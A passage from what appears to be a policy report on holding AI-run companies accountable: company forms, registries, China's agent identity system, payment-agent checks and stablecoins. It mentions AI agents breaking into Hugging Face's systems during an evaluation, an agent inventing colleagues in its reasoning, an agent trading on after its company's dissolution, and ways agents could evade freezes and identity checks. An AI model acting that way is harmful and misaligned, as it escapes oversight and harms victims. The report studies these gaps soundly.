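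Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would instead rely on the agent's need for resources. But an A-corp can lose only what a court can take. In this example, an A-corp with $1 million within the court's reach would go ahead, while one with more than $33.3 million would hesitate if the fine were that high. A minimum capital requirement of $34 million would keep out nearly every small business, so regulators who relied on money alone would also have to get much better at catching offenders. If they caught nine in ten offenders, a minimum of about $11.1 million would be enough.

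### The remedies and their gaps

Hoel and Aguirre mainly propose requiring a responsible human in every company. According to Markovic, this person would have to be identifiable, have real control of the company and answer for its actions. The rule would cover every company that a jurisdiction charters or that operates there. Requiring real control would be stricter than the Argentine bills, none of which clearly requires the responsible person to be able to switch the AI off. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human.

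Extending the rule to companies that operate in a jurisdiction but were formed elsewhere would cover the Marshall Islands firms in their scenario. They concede that they haven't settled how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, and such restrictions would probably be difficult under existing law. American states can make outside companies register before doing business there, but usually not if a company, such as a web shop, only ships goods to customers from outside the state.

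The problem could be worse within the European Union. In *Inspire Art* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands could not impose its own minimum capital and directors' liability rules on companies formed in another member state to avoid Dutch law. If a single member state accepted M-corps, the others might struggle to require that those companies have a responsible human. The EU could probably be stricter with companies from the Marshall Islands, which have no such protection.

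The proposal to require a human in control also calls for a national registry of AI agents, with identifiers like licence plates that tie each agent to a human supervisor. China's national identity system for agents is the closest working example. Such a registry would list agents, whereas the A-corp registry lists companies, so officials would have to decide whether seventeen copies of an agent need seventeen identifiers. A single identifier for all of them would still lead to the supervisor, which matters most when someone has to pay.

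They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Readable records would help a prosecutor prove what an M-corp intended, but there could be millions of documents. Someone who read one a minute would need more than eight working years to finish a million, so other AI systems would have to do most of the searching. Readable reasoning can also be false, as when one of Andon Labs' agents wrote in clear English about four colleagues it had invented.

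Finally, they suggest that updated FATF standards could cut M-corps off from banks. Banks should already turn away a company that admits it has no human owner, so a new standard would mainly affect companies that have an owner on paper but nobody in control. It would require banks to ask who can stop the software, which they don't normally do. This may be the most practical cross-border remedy, because banks in most countries already follow FATF standards and a web shop that takes card payments needs an account somewhere. Agents that work only in cryptocurrency would be harder to exclude.

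### Owning a company and controlling it

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object, with good reason, that a law requiring a human in control can name a controller without giving her actual control. A supervisor whose agent makes thousands of decisions a day will either approve most of them unread or slow the business until the AI is no longer worth using. Some supervisors will be abroad, dead or penniless. Imprisoning a supervisor for harm she could not have prevented would be unfair and would deter nobody.

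Hoel and Aguirre have an equally good reply to the A-corp. It would have a human owner, but she would not have to direct anything and would usually lose no more than she had invested. If she stayed passive, the A-corp would be an absentee firm with better records. It could also go to court in its own name, so the agent meant to protect the company's money could use the courts to defend it against regulators.

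Both sides want an identifiable human behind every AI-run business, an official registry and duties that nobody can opt out of. They disagree mainly about whether that human must control the business or may only own it. A compromise would require an A-corp's owner to keep the power to stop its agents and cancel their keys, much as Delaware's draft requires applicants to swear that they can terminate their agents. The owner would not have to approve each decision, but if she learned of a crime and let it continue, prosecutors could charge her. She would therefore have the same reason to refuse as the manager with the $200,000 bonus.

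Supporters of company forms for AI also argue that governments can dissolve the companies they create. A state that regrets chartering an A-corp can end it without killing or imprisoning anyone. This fits the traditional view that a company is the state's creation. *From Slaves to Synths?* contrasts this view with a "realist" theory, in which companies develop interests and identities of their own, though that theory is more popular with scholars than with judges and legislators.

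Hoel worries that AI systems with rights would be harder to shut down, since in his view rights exist to provide freedom from control. But Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every case that matters for safety, even if some future AI systems counted as natural persons with a right to go on existing. The switch would have to suspend a system reversibly, by saving its model and current state, and permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, an A-corp should be even easier to close, because it has only a company's rights.

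Their argument concerns what a court would allow, but dissolution often fails for practical reasons. Delaware cannot dissolve a Marshall Islands company. After Tern Heaters lost its Delaware charter, its agent kept selling heaters because no supplier or customer had any reason to check. The A-corp registry could improve on this because, once the registrar removed a company's public key, any bank or hosting firm that checked signatures would reject the company's next request. A regulator could then cut off the company's trade within minutes without finding its servers, but only if businesses checked signatures.

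A registrar would have to remove every company in a group of a thousand. It could remove them together if they all had the same registered owner, but if each had a different nominee, it would first have to find the links between them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Markovic mentions, Salib and Goldstein had already argued that giving AI some rights could make people safer, because an AI that can own property and rely on contracts has something to lose from a conflict with humans. The argument seems more convincing for an agent that expects to trade for years than for one that can empty its account and start again under a new name.

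### When there is a developer to sue

Neither proposal is law, and courts can already deal with many harmful AI agents when the defendant is a known company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares. Blycha and colleagues cite the case when explaining that the law now traces an AI system's actions back to a legal person and ultimately to humans.

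California has put part of this approach into AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. If a shop's AI agent cheats a customer, the statute covers the shop that used the agent, the firm that adapted the model and the laboratory that trained it.

AB 316 removes only that one defence. A claimant must still prove her case, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly to blame. AI companies have also raised defences unrelated to autonomy. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes two lawsuits by parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after using chatbots. In both cases, the parents knew which company to sue. Character.AI argued that it was a service, not a product, and that its chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive. A federal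 judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. OpenAI also invoked free speech, and argued that the boy in its case had got around the chatbot's safeguards.

The same is true of a much larger case. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California could choose a defendant without knowing how many agents took part or whether they shared a goal. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and can pay a large judgment. If AB 316 applies to the state's claims, OpenAI cannot use the defence that its agents acted on their own, and much of the argument will probably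 be about what the company should have foreseen.

Suppose instead that the agents had belonged to an absentee firm and run on an open-source model that someone had modified and released under a pseudonym. AB 316 would cover whoever modified the model and whoever used it, but it would not help California identify them. The laboratory that trained the original model would be easier to find, but it would not have the agents' logs, and it could argue with some justification that it could not have foreseen what strangers would do with an altered copy.

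An A-corp registry might give California the owner's name in that case, if the firm had registered and the owner was genuine. A responsible human would help if that person really controlled the firm. Without either, the state could still sue the firm and might win by default, as the CFTC did against Ooki DAO, but it would then have to find the firm's money.

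## China's national identity system for AI agents

An A-corp registry would let a bank or hosting firm check which company is responsible for an AI agent. Chinese state bodies have built a system that would let a business confirm that a verified person or company is responsible for an agent, but only the authorities could find out who. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the system in July, before its planned launch in the third quarter.

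The four authors also helped build the system. Yifan He founded and runs Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that co-developed it and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three authors work for Chinese state bodies that take part in it. Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system, so what is known about its workings comes mainly from people with an interest in its success. The authors are unusually frank about its weaknesses, though, and several of the criticisms below are theirs.

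### Linking an agent to its owner

Lin, a hypothetical trader in Chengdu, has an AI agent that sells second-hand cameras. To link the agent to herself, she opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The service scans her face to verify her identity.

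The ministry then tells SIC that Lin is a real person and gives it a reference number for her, but not her name. SIC would receive the same number if she came back. Any other organisation using the service would receive a different one, so the two could not match their records by number. SIC issues Lin a digital identity, and she can link more agents later without repeating the face scan.

Next she installs SIC's connector software on her computer. Her agent signs its actions with a private key, which never leaves the agent. SIC registers the matching public key and issues an agent credential, a digitally signed record that ties the key to Lin's digital identity. The credential contains neither her name nor her reference number. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

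He and colleagues call this arrangement "split-knowledge binding". The police ministry has a record of whose reference number it is but not of the agent, while SIC has a record of which agents go with the number but not of whose it is. Someone who stole only one of these databases couldn't link agents to their owners, as they could if they stole a single database containing both.

The Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, already had its half of the system. That half operates under the ministry's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), rules that let people prove who they are online with a number or certificate that doesn't display their name. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reports that the service's app had more than 16 million downloads when the service launched that July.

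### One sale, two links

Zhao, a buyer in Wuhan, pays Lin's agent 8,000 yuan on an online marketplace for a camera that doesn't exist. To get his money back, he needs to trace the sale to the agent and the agent to Lin.

The marketplace can supply evidence connecting the sale to the agent. It accepts sales only from agents with a credential, so when the agent created the sale, Lin's connector generated a new proof that the request came from an agent with a verified principal, and the marketplace checked and kept that proof. If the agent also signed its messages, Zhao can show that whoever wrote them had the agent's private key.

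This evidence may not distinguish one piece of software from another. Subagents that share Lin's connector also share her agent's key, so the seventeen copies in the A-corp paper's example would look like one agent, though the evidence would still link them all to Lin.

Neither Zhao nor the marketplace can find out Lin's name, so Zhao has to persuade the police or a court to start a trace. That authority orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the police ministry to say whose number it is, and no one else sees both answers.

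The trace gives the name of someone who passed a face scan and agreed to link this agent. It doesn't show that Lin told the agent to cheat, knew about the sale or has 8,000 yuan. Zhao would need ordinary evidence for all of that. Zhao may not get that far, since the police might well decide that one missing camera doesn't justify two official orders. He et al. accept that victims depend on the authorities, and regard this as a trade-off for keeping names away from companies.

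### Whether a victim needs a name

He and colleagues argue that visibility, reputation and prevention are all useful but none is sufficient alone, because when an agent commits fraud or breaks a contract, only attribution (tracing the action to an agent and then to a principal) can support a legal remedy. Zhao could have a perfect record of everything the agent did and still have nobody to sue. A bad review may warn the next buyer, but it won't return Zhao's money. Technical limits on what agents can do may prevent many frauds but not all, and the victims of the rest will need a defendant.

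This is convincing for a claim for damages but seems too strong for remedies in general. The marketplace could have held Zhao's payment until the camera arrived, or refunded him from a deposit, without knowing Lin's name. The CFTC also won an order that covered Ooki DAO's web hosts without naming most of the DAO's members. Attribution alone isn't enough either, as Ofcom found with 4chan.

The Chinese system also weakens some of the alternatives. If the marketplace bans Lin's agent, she can link a new one and start again with no bad reviews, and the marketplace won't know that both agents have the same owner. SIC can partly fix this by revoking the credentials of every agent linked to her reference number. Any service that checks credentials would then reject those agents' next requests.

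This power could stop all of a business's agents with one decision, without anyone learning the owner's name, but it could also shut down an honest trader by mistake. SIC's procedures allow it to act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues admit that nobody has settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

### How much to record

A service can ask an agent to prove its identity once per session, for every call (a single request, such as listing a camera or taking a payment) or with every message. More frequent proof gives victims better evidence and gives services a more detailed record of what the agent does. The table shows each choice applied to Zhao's purchase.

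| When the agent proves its identity | What Zhao could show | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing from the identity system | No extra records |
| Once per session | The agent was connected when the sale took place | The marketplace knows when the agent visits |
| At every call | The agent made the request that created the sale | The marketplace can follow the agent's requests over time |
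| With every message | The agent wrote the promise to send a camera | The marketplace also holds signed proof of what the agent wrote |

The Chinese system records calls at services that require a credential, but He and colleagues had not confirmed whether agents would also routinely sign each message. If agents don't sign them, Zhao has good evidence of the sale but must rely on the marketplace's ordinary chat log to prove the lie. Checking every call also makes revocation quick, whereas with one check per session, a revoked agent could carry on until the session ended.

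The loss of privacy is greater when services share records. An agent has the same public address everywhere, so two marketplaces could combine their records and track it across both. They could not learn who owns the agent from its credential, but they might from its behaviour. One example, from He and colleagues, is an agent that books appointments for a single household. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI*, by researchers at two Beijing universities, likewise criticises traditional authentication because it lets outsiders link an agent's sessions.

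SIC can see a wider pattern than any one marketplace can, because all of Lin's agents share her reference number and SIC can combine them into one profile. He and colleagues describe this profile as "one compelled disclosure away from a name". Giving each agent a different number would prevent SIC from building the profile, but would make it harder to revoke or trace all of one person's agents together.

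Identifying agents more openly also creates a privacy risk. He et al. report that commercial agent credentials mostly let the platform know who is behind every agent, which gives each platform a list of names that it could misuse or hackers could steal. Their design removes that risk but leaves a larger privacy risk with the state.

### Who is at the end of the trace

The system can reliably trace an agent only to the person who linked it. He and colleagues call someone who links an agent on another person's behalf a "straw principal", or nominee. They expect a black market in verified people, as has happened with other real-name systems. Since the ministry scans each face only once, a single recruit could link a thousand agents. Requiring a new scan for every agent would make recruits more expensive but also annoy honest owners.

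A single scan also can't show whether the owner is still alive. If the founder of Tern Heaters had linked its agent before dying, the credential would apparently have kept working, and a trace would have correctly identified the founder, who was dead. Asking owners to repeat the scan every year, as some pension funds ask for proof of life, would catch such cases, but not those in which a living owner has lost control of the agent.

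The case that may matter most for AI-run businesses is a principal that is itself a company, which He and colleagues mention only briefly. The system checks the company against a state database of registered organisations, and a trace ends with the company's name. They concentrate on individuals because company identities are mostly public anyway. But with Marram Lamps, the difficult part of the search starts after the company's name is known. Chinese companies must also register a legal representative, a person who acts for the company, so an investigator would have somebody to question, though that person could be a nominee too.

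Many agents may never enter the system, because linking is voluntary and services may accept calls without a credential. An operator who wanted to hide would presumably use only services that don't require one. According to He and colleagues, a person who never links an agent "is not responsible for it", but this can only be true inside the system. A court could still hold that person responsible using bank records or server bills.

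### Two agencies and one state

The split protects Lin well against a marketplace, a hacker or a curious official at one agency, but not against a Chinese authority that can compel both sides of the split, as He and colleagues state. Law and policy require a valid legal order at each step, though no technical control would block an improper one.

The separation may be weaker than it looks, because the Ministry of Public Security runs the identity service and also oversees China's police. In a criminal investigation, the police would have to go outside their own ministry only for SIC's half. They would request the other half from colleagues, though that order would still leave a record.

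Abuse would also be hard to detect. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to reconstruct a whole trace, because whoever did so would learn both halves. The authorities don't notify the person they have identified. As necessary reforms, He and colleagues propose adding an independent oversight body, published statistics on traces and a periodic review of when tracing is allowed.

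A "threshold" scheme would protect better against abuse. It would divide the power to identify an owner among, say, five keyholders. Any three could trace an owner together, but it would be computationally impossible for fewer to do so. He and colleagues concede this advantage, but they didn't use the scheme because it would have meant re-engineering the police ministry's national service. They add that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway, so the protection would depend on how independent those people were.

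He et al. argue that whether a country should adopt such a system depends on whether owners have more reason to fear companies or the state. If companies are the greater threat, it makes sense to hide owners' names from companies and leave the state able to identify them ("escrow"). If the state is the greater threat, owners should keep control themselves. And if courts don't credibly restrain the authorities, the answer is "do not deploy escrow here". He et al. decline to say whether China passes this test, because they say this requires a legal analysis outside their expertise. That is a large omission, since by their own reasoning the case for adopting the system depends almost entirely on the answer.

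### Did it launch?

By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public report that the system had launched, and no figures for linked agents or traces. The launch may be late, or the operators may have started the system quietly. He and colleagues promised to publish usage figures after the launch, as ranges where the exact numbers are government data, but set no date. They also committed not to treat a low number of traces as a success, which is sensible because a low number could equally mean that hardly anyone uses the system.

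Several similar Chinese schemes have started, and their figures are easy to mistake for this one's. In July, Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported that organisers had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under seven new national standards, which are non-binding guidance. According to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026), the standards are meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents.

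The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has its own identity network for agents. It began a trial in Beijing and extended it to Xiamen on 18 September, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the network is open to the public. In October CNNIC, which also issues addresses for the SIC system, introduced a platform with Alibaba Cloud that gives agents "digital passports", according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). Unless the operators connect these schemes, an investigator in China may first have to find out which of four registers an agent is in.

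In May the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued a general policy on AI agents with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, according to its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Its *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026) set out more specific rules in November. From 1 March 2027, people and organisations will be able to apply for a digital identity on a state-planned blockchain network. The police ministry will verify individuals, as it does for SIC's system.

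Applying is voluntary. The rules set out how people, public bodies, companies and industrial equipment can obtain an identity, but for AI agents they only encourage its use. It is unclear whether SIC's system will become part of this network. The June draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《促进分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2026), provided for "real-name identity credentials", but the final version drops this term from the same articles.

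Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry will require identity codes on devices sold with AI agents installed, but this comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation. Even if the report is accurate, a code on a phone identifies the phone, not the person responsible for the agent.

Outside critics have focused on the identity systems for people. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) reports that when the police ministry's service launched, digital rights activists objected that it increased government control. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) makes a similar case against the November rules, objecting that the identifiers are permanent, that the rules establish no independent oversight, and that links to tax, transport and digital currency could let the authorities connect a person's finances, movements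 and online activity.

These objections apply at least as strongly to agents. Logging in to a website reveals that someone visited it, while an agent that shops, books travel and pays on its owner's behalf could leave a record of much of the owner's life. The group also doubts that the system is really voluntary when the government promotes it so actively. He and colleagues partly agree, since they expect the pressure to link agents to grow as more services require credentials. They write that if linking became compulsory, they would have to reassess from the beginning whether the system is appropriate.

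### The European wallet

The European Union's digital identity wallet, by contrast, holds a person's credentials and lets her decide what to reveal each time. She could prove that she is over 18, for example, without giving her date of birth.

He and his colleagues see three problems with using such a wallet for agents. The owner can choose to reveal nothing. An agent that makes thousands of decisions cannot keep asking her what to disclose. And if she is unwilling or unavailable, the authorities have no built-in way to identify her.

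The first two seem less serious than the third. Linking an agent is voluntary in China too, and in either system a marketplace can refuse agents that prove nothing. An owner could also give her agent standing permission to disclose certain facts. But if Lin used a European wallet to prove only that she was a verified trader, there might be no agency that could later connect the agent to her. A cautious marketplace would therefore ask for her name before the first sale, as would every other marketplace her agent used. Although the wallet formally gives her more control, businesses could know more about her than they would under the Chinese system.

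The wallet may also protect her from governments less well than the law intends. EU law forbids credential issuers, including governments, from tracking how a person uses a credential unless that person permits it. He and colleagues point out that under the current technical design, a credential carries the same signature every time its owner presents it. An issuer that obtained a marketplace's records could recognise its own signature and identify the credential's owner. He and his colleagues have an interest in finding faults with a rival design, but this fault is specific enough for others to check.

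### When the buyer is abroad

Suppose Zhao lived in Leeds. The marketplace could tell a British trading standards officer that a verified person in China is responsible for the agent, but not who that person is. She would have to ask the Chinese authorities to run the trace, and as a civil regulator she might have no right to use mutual legal assistance. For an ordinary foreign seller, the marketplace might at least have a name to give her. Hiding names from businesses therefore hinders foreign investigators more than Chinese ones, who can order the trace themselves.

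No agreement yet exists for one country to recognise another's agent identities, according to He and colleagues. They predict that countries will recognise identities only from legal systems they trust. In their example, a country whose courts restrain the authorities receives a request to trace an agent's owner from a country whose courts do not. It should refuse unless the request meets its own legal standards, because the alleged fraudster might be a dissident. But a credential is much less useful to a business if nobody will trace the owner when something goes wrong. Businesses would therefore prefer agents from countries whose courts their own country trusts, and the agent economy would split along that line.

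Some split is likely, but it may be less complete than this suggests. Countries that don't trust each other's courts still trade, partly because buyers can pay on delivery or use a payment firm that gives refunds. Sellers of cheap cameras could probably manage without recognised credentials, but an agent borrowing money abroad might need them.

He and colleagues suggest testing the prediction against the pattern of future recognition agreements. It would be supported if countries that trust each other's courts reached agreements while others tried and failed. A lack of agreements alone would prove little, because agent identities are new and the technical standards differ.

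China's November rules encourage identity providers to arrange "secure and controllable" recognition with foreign providers, but don't specify what a foreign system must do to qualify. A foreign company can also apply for a Chinese identity directly, which makes recognition unnecessary. A business could then hold one identity in each bloc, and its AI agent could easily keep track of which to use. Chinese authorities could trace the Chinese identity, and the company's home country could trace the other.

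But the foreign company has to prove only its own identity, and it can do so with a document from a law firm in its home country. An American law firm could truthfully confirm that Marram Group is a registered company, and Marram might then receive a Chinese identity even though no human owns or controls it.

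## Identity checks on agents that buy and pay

Payment companies are building identity checks to help shops decide whether to accept orders from AI agents, a narrower purpose than that of China's checks. These know-your-agent checks verify which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as the agent equivalent of the checks banks make on customers. They could also help regulators trace AI-run businesses, since most of these have to pay suppliers.

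### From agent IDs to delegated authority

Much of the early research came from Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his colleagues. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed tagging some of an agent's actions, such as purchases, with an identifier that links them to the agent, its user, and the companies that developed and ran it.

Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out what such an identifier would need. An aircraft's tail number identifies a particular aircraft and can be used to look up its maintenance history. An agent ID would similarly identify one instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session, and link to information such as past incidents and any other agents it had created. Anyone relying on the ID would need to know that it hadn't been altered, that it came from its stated author, and that it belonged to the agent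 presenting it. Digital signatures and similar tools can help with all three, but they can't show whether the author is trustworthy, a question the paper leaves aside.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", which means verifying a person or company and linking that identity to an agent. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action. In the paper's example of a company run by agents, each agent has at least one human who can answer for its actions. But the general definition also allows an agent to be bound to a corporation, which might have no human in control.

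An ID also doesn't show that anyone has allowed the agent to spend money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using three signed digital records, or tokens, to show this. The first identifies the user, much like logging in to a website with a Google account. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. A shop could check all three and refuse an order that exceeded the limits.

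Without such identity checks, an agent often uses its owner's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that websites then can't easily tell the agent's actions from the owner's.

### One purchase

Avocet Frames is an invented picture-framing business in Bristol. Its owner, Priya, uses an AI agent to order supplies. The purchase below combines parts of several schemes because none covers every step.

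When Priya opened the company's bank account, the bank checked her passport and the company's registration, then issued a card. She now signs an instruction for the agent to buy picture glass by Friday for no more than £200. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South described it in 2025, this instruction is an "Intent Mandate". Once the agent finds a suitable offer, a "Cart Mandate" records the exact purchase. Priya can sign that too, or the agent can generate it for her if the offer meets her conditions precisely. The current AP2 specification has a "Checkout Mandate" for the purchase and a linked "Payment Mandate" for the payment.

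The agent then visits a glass wholesaler's website. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, agents register with the payment network, which publishes their public keys in a directory. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, can check the signature on the wholesaler's behalf.

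Cloudflare confirms that the agent's request is signed and looks up the public key. It checks that the signature hasn't expired (in the published example, signatures last an hour). It also checks that nobody has recently used the same one-off number, because a thief might have copied an earlier request. The request must include a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Finally, Cloudflare reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed and uses the key to check that the signature matches it.

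If everything matches, the wholesaler takes the order. The agent pays with a token that stands in for Priya's card number, her bank approves the payment, and the network records it. The table shows what each step establishes.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The bank verifies its customer | A real person opened the account for a registered company | Whether she still controls the business |
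| Priya signs the instruction | Someone with her signing key approved these limits | Whether the company had authorised her to do so |
| The agent signs its request | Someone or something used a registered key | Which copy of the agent used it |
| Cloudflare checks the signature | Nobody altered the request or reused an old one | Whether the agent is following Priya's instructions |
| The network records the payment | Which account paid, how much and when | Who must pay if the deal goes wrong |

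Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature means a request "comes from a trustworthy source". That seems too strong, because the signature shows only that the request came from something with a registered key, and Visa's approval of an agent isn't a guarantee of its owner. South notes that Web Bot Auth, the method underlying both card schemes, authenticates the platform that runs an agent. A platform might run agents for thousands of businesses, so an investigator may still have to ask the platform or the bank which business placed an order.

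### Who answers for a bad order

Suppose Priya's agent orders £2,000 worth of mirrors instead. Under the law of agency, an agent that reasonably appears to have authority can bind a business, even if the business never gave it that authority. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how courts will adapt this rule to AI.

If the wholesaler saw only a valid signature, it could argue that Avocet appeared to have authorised the order. That argument would be much weaker if the wholesaler had also seen the £200 limit. A more informative credential can therefore protect the buyer but weaken the seller's claim, so some sellers may have a reason not to ask for one.

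Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols also can't establish whether someone validly granted an agent its authority. For example, an employee could connect an agent to the company card without permission, and the agent would still pass every technical check.

People who buy from an AI-run shop have some legal protection. According to South and colleagues, 49 American states have adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions. It can give relief to someone who makes a mistake when dealing with an automated system that offers no reasonable way to correct it. If a customer typed 100 lamps instead of 10 and the shop's agent refused to change the order, she might not have to pay for all of them, but she would still need to find someone to refund her money.

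Payment companies are trying to settle part of this among themselves. One of AP2's stated aims is to give payment networks evidence that helps establish who is accountable and liable. PayPal's description of the protocol ties accountability to the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent. This is sensible, but it helps only if at least one of them exists, can be found and has money.

### Card schemes compared with stablecoins

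Visa's and Mastercard's schemes help a shop recognise a registered agent, while AP2 records what the agent's user wanted, so a shop could use both. *From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025) lists what Visa's protocol is supposed to establish: whether the agent is authorised, which consumer is behind it and whether it can complete the payment. The list doesn't include who can stop the agent. Another protocol, KYAPay, is for an agent's first visit to a service where its owner has no account. It puts verified identity details and payment information in one token, so the agent can sign up and pay in a single step.

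It is hard to tell how many businesses use any of these schemes. Forestell, a Visa executive, cites a figure of more than 175 million places, but this counts everywhere that accepts Visa, whether or not it checks agents. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether agent identity systems would work at scale.

A year later the checks were still partly experimental. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business Kinexys, and the business-payments firms BILL and Billtrust. These pilots may matter more for AI-run businesses than consumer shopping does, since a business that buys through agents could meet the same checks from many suppliers.

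The schemes also need to work together. Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for identifying agents use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities. In September, PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard were developing a common framework with Ant International, a payments company. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reported that both companies had also released products for managing the risks of AI agents.

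An agent can avoid most of these checks by paying in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The best-known method is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. It requires no account, card or name. When an agent requests a service, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server checks the payment and delivers the service.

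The seller learns that the payer controls a wallet with enough money in it, which may be all a seller of weather data wants to know. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, notes that authentication "verifies access but does not establish attribution", so the seller may still not know who is responsible for the payment.

Agents can also have identities on a blockchain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that an agent proves its identity by using its private key to sign a message that the other party chooses. This stops an impostor who knows only the identifier, but not one who has stolen the key.

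Developers on Ethereum have proposed a standard called ERC-8004 for public registries of agents. One registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description, another collects feedback, and a third records checks by outsiders. Anyone can register an agent without proving their identity. An investigator in any country can read the entries without asking a company for permission, which is an advantage over a bank's files. But a dishonest operator could create a hundred agents to give its own agents good feedback, and an agent's owner can sell its registry entry along with its reputation.

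| Scheme | What a seller can check | Who has verified a person or company | Who could stop the next payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | That a registered agent signed the request | The bank that issued the card | The bank or the card network |
| AP2 with a card | What the user authorised | The bank that issued the card | The bank or the card network |
| Stablecoin from a self-held wallet | That the wallet can pay | Possibly nobody | The stablecoin's issuer |
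| Blockchain registry | The agent's entry and feedback | Possibly nobody | Nobody, through the registry alone |

The distinction between cards and crypto is becoming less clear. Cloudflare has added x402 to its toolkit for building agents and plans to add the Visa and Mastercard schemes. Visa's crypto division released a new version of Visa CLI, its own wallet for AI agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

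### Stablecoin issuers and the travel rule

Governments can control stablecoins more easily than bitcoin, because a company issues them and can usually freeze them. Under the GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, issuers must be able to block and freeze coins when legally required. The act also treats issuers as financial institutions, which must verify their customers and guard against money laundering.

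But a stablecoin issuer's customers are mainly the firms that buy coins from it directly. Someone who later receives the coins in her own wallet may not be a customer. If the agent at Tern Heaters had kept its takings in stablecoins, the issuer might have been able to freeze them without knowing whose they were. The agent could have avoided a freeze by exchanging the coins for ether beforehand.

The "travel rule" also requires a financial firm that sends money to pass on details of the payer and the recipient. The FATF extended its version from banks to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019. If Avocet's agent tells an exchange to send $5,000 in stablecoins to the wholesaler's account at a second exchange, the first exchange must give the second one Avocet's name and account details, along with the wholesaler's name. Both exchanges can then check the names against sanctions lists.

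The American rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, while the European Union applies its rule to cryptocurrency transfers of any size. An agent making many small cryptocurrency payments might therefore fall under the rule in Paris but not in New York.

The rule places its duties on intermediaries, so if both sides hold their own wallets, no intermediary has to collect or send their names. If an exchange handles a payment from Marram Lamps, the online shop whose chain of owners ends in software, it may report the payer's name accurately, but that name belongs to a company that no human controls. The rule also doesn't require anyone to mention that an agent ordered the payment.

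Financial regulators have mostly discussed AI agents as tools that firms or consumers use, not as customers. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. In January 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI in retail finance that included more autonomous systems.

American rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity, and they define a customer as a person, a term that includes companies. This suggests that a company run by an agent can be the customer, but the agent itself can't. *How to Count AIs* says that before lending to an ordinary LLC, a bank checks the state register, identifies the managers and contacts them to confirm that the applicant has authority. For Marram, the bank could check the register, but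 it might then have to ask the agent to confirm its own authority.

### Getting round the checks

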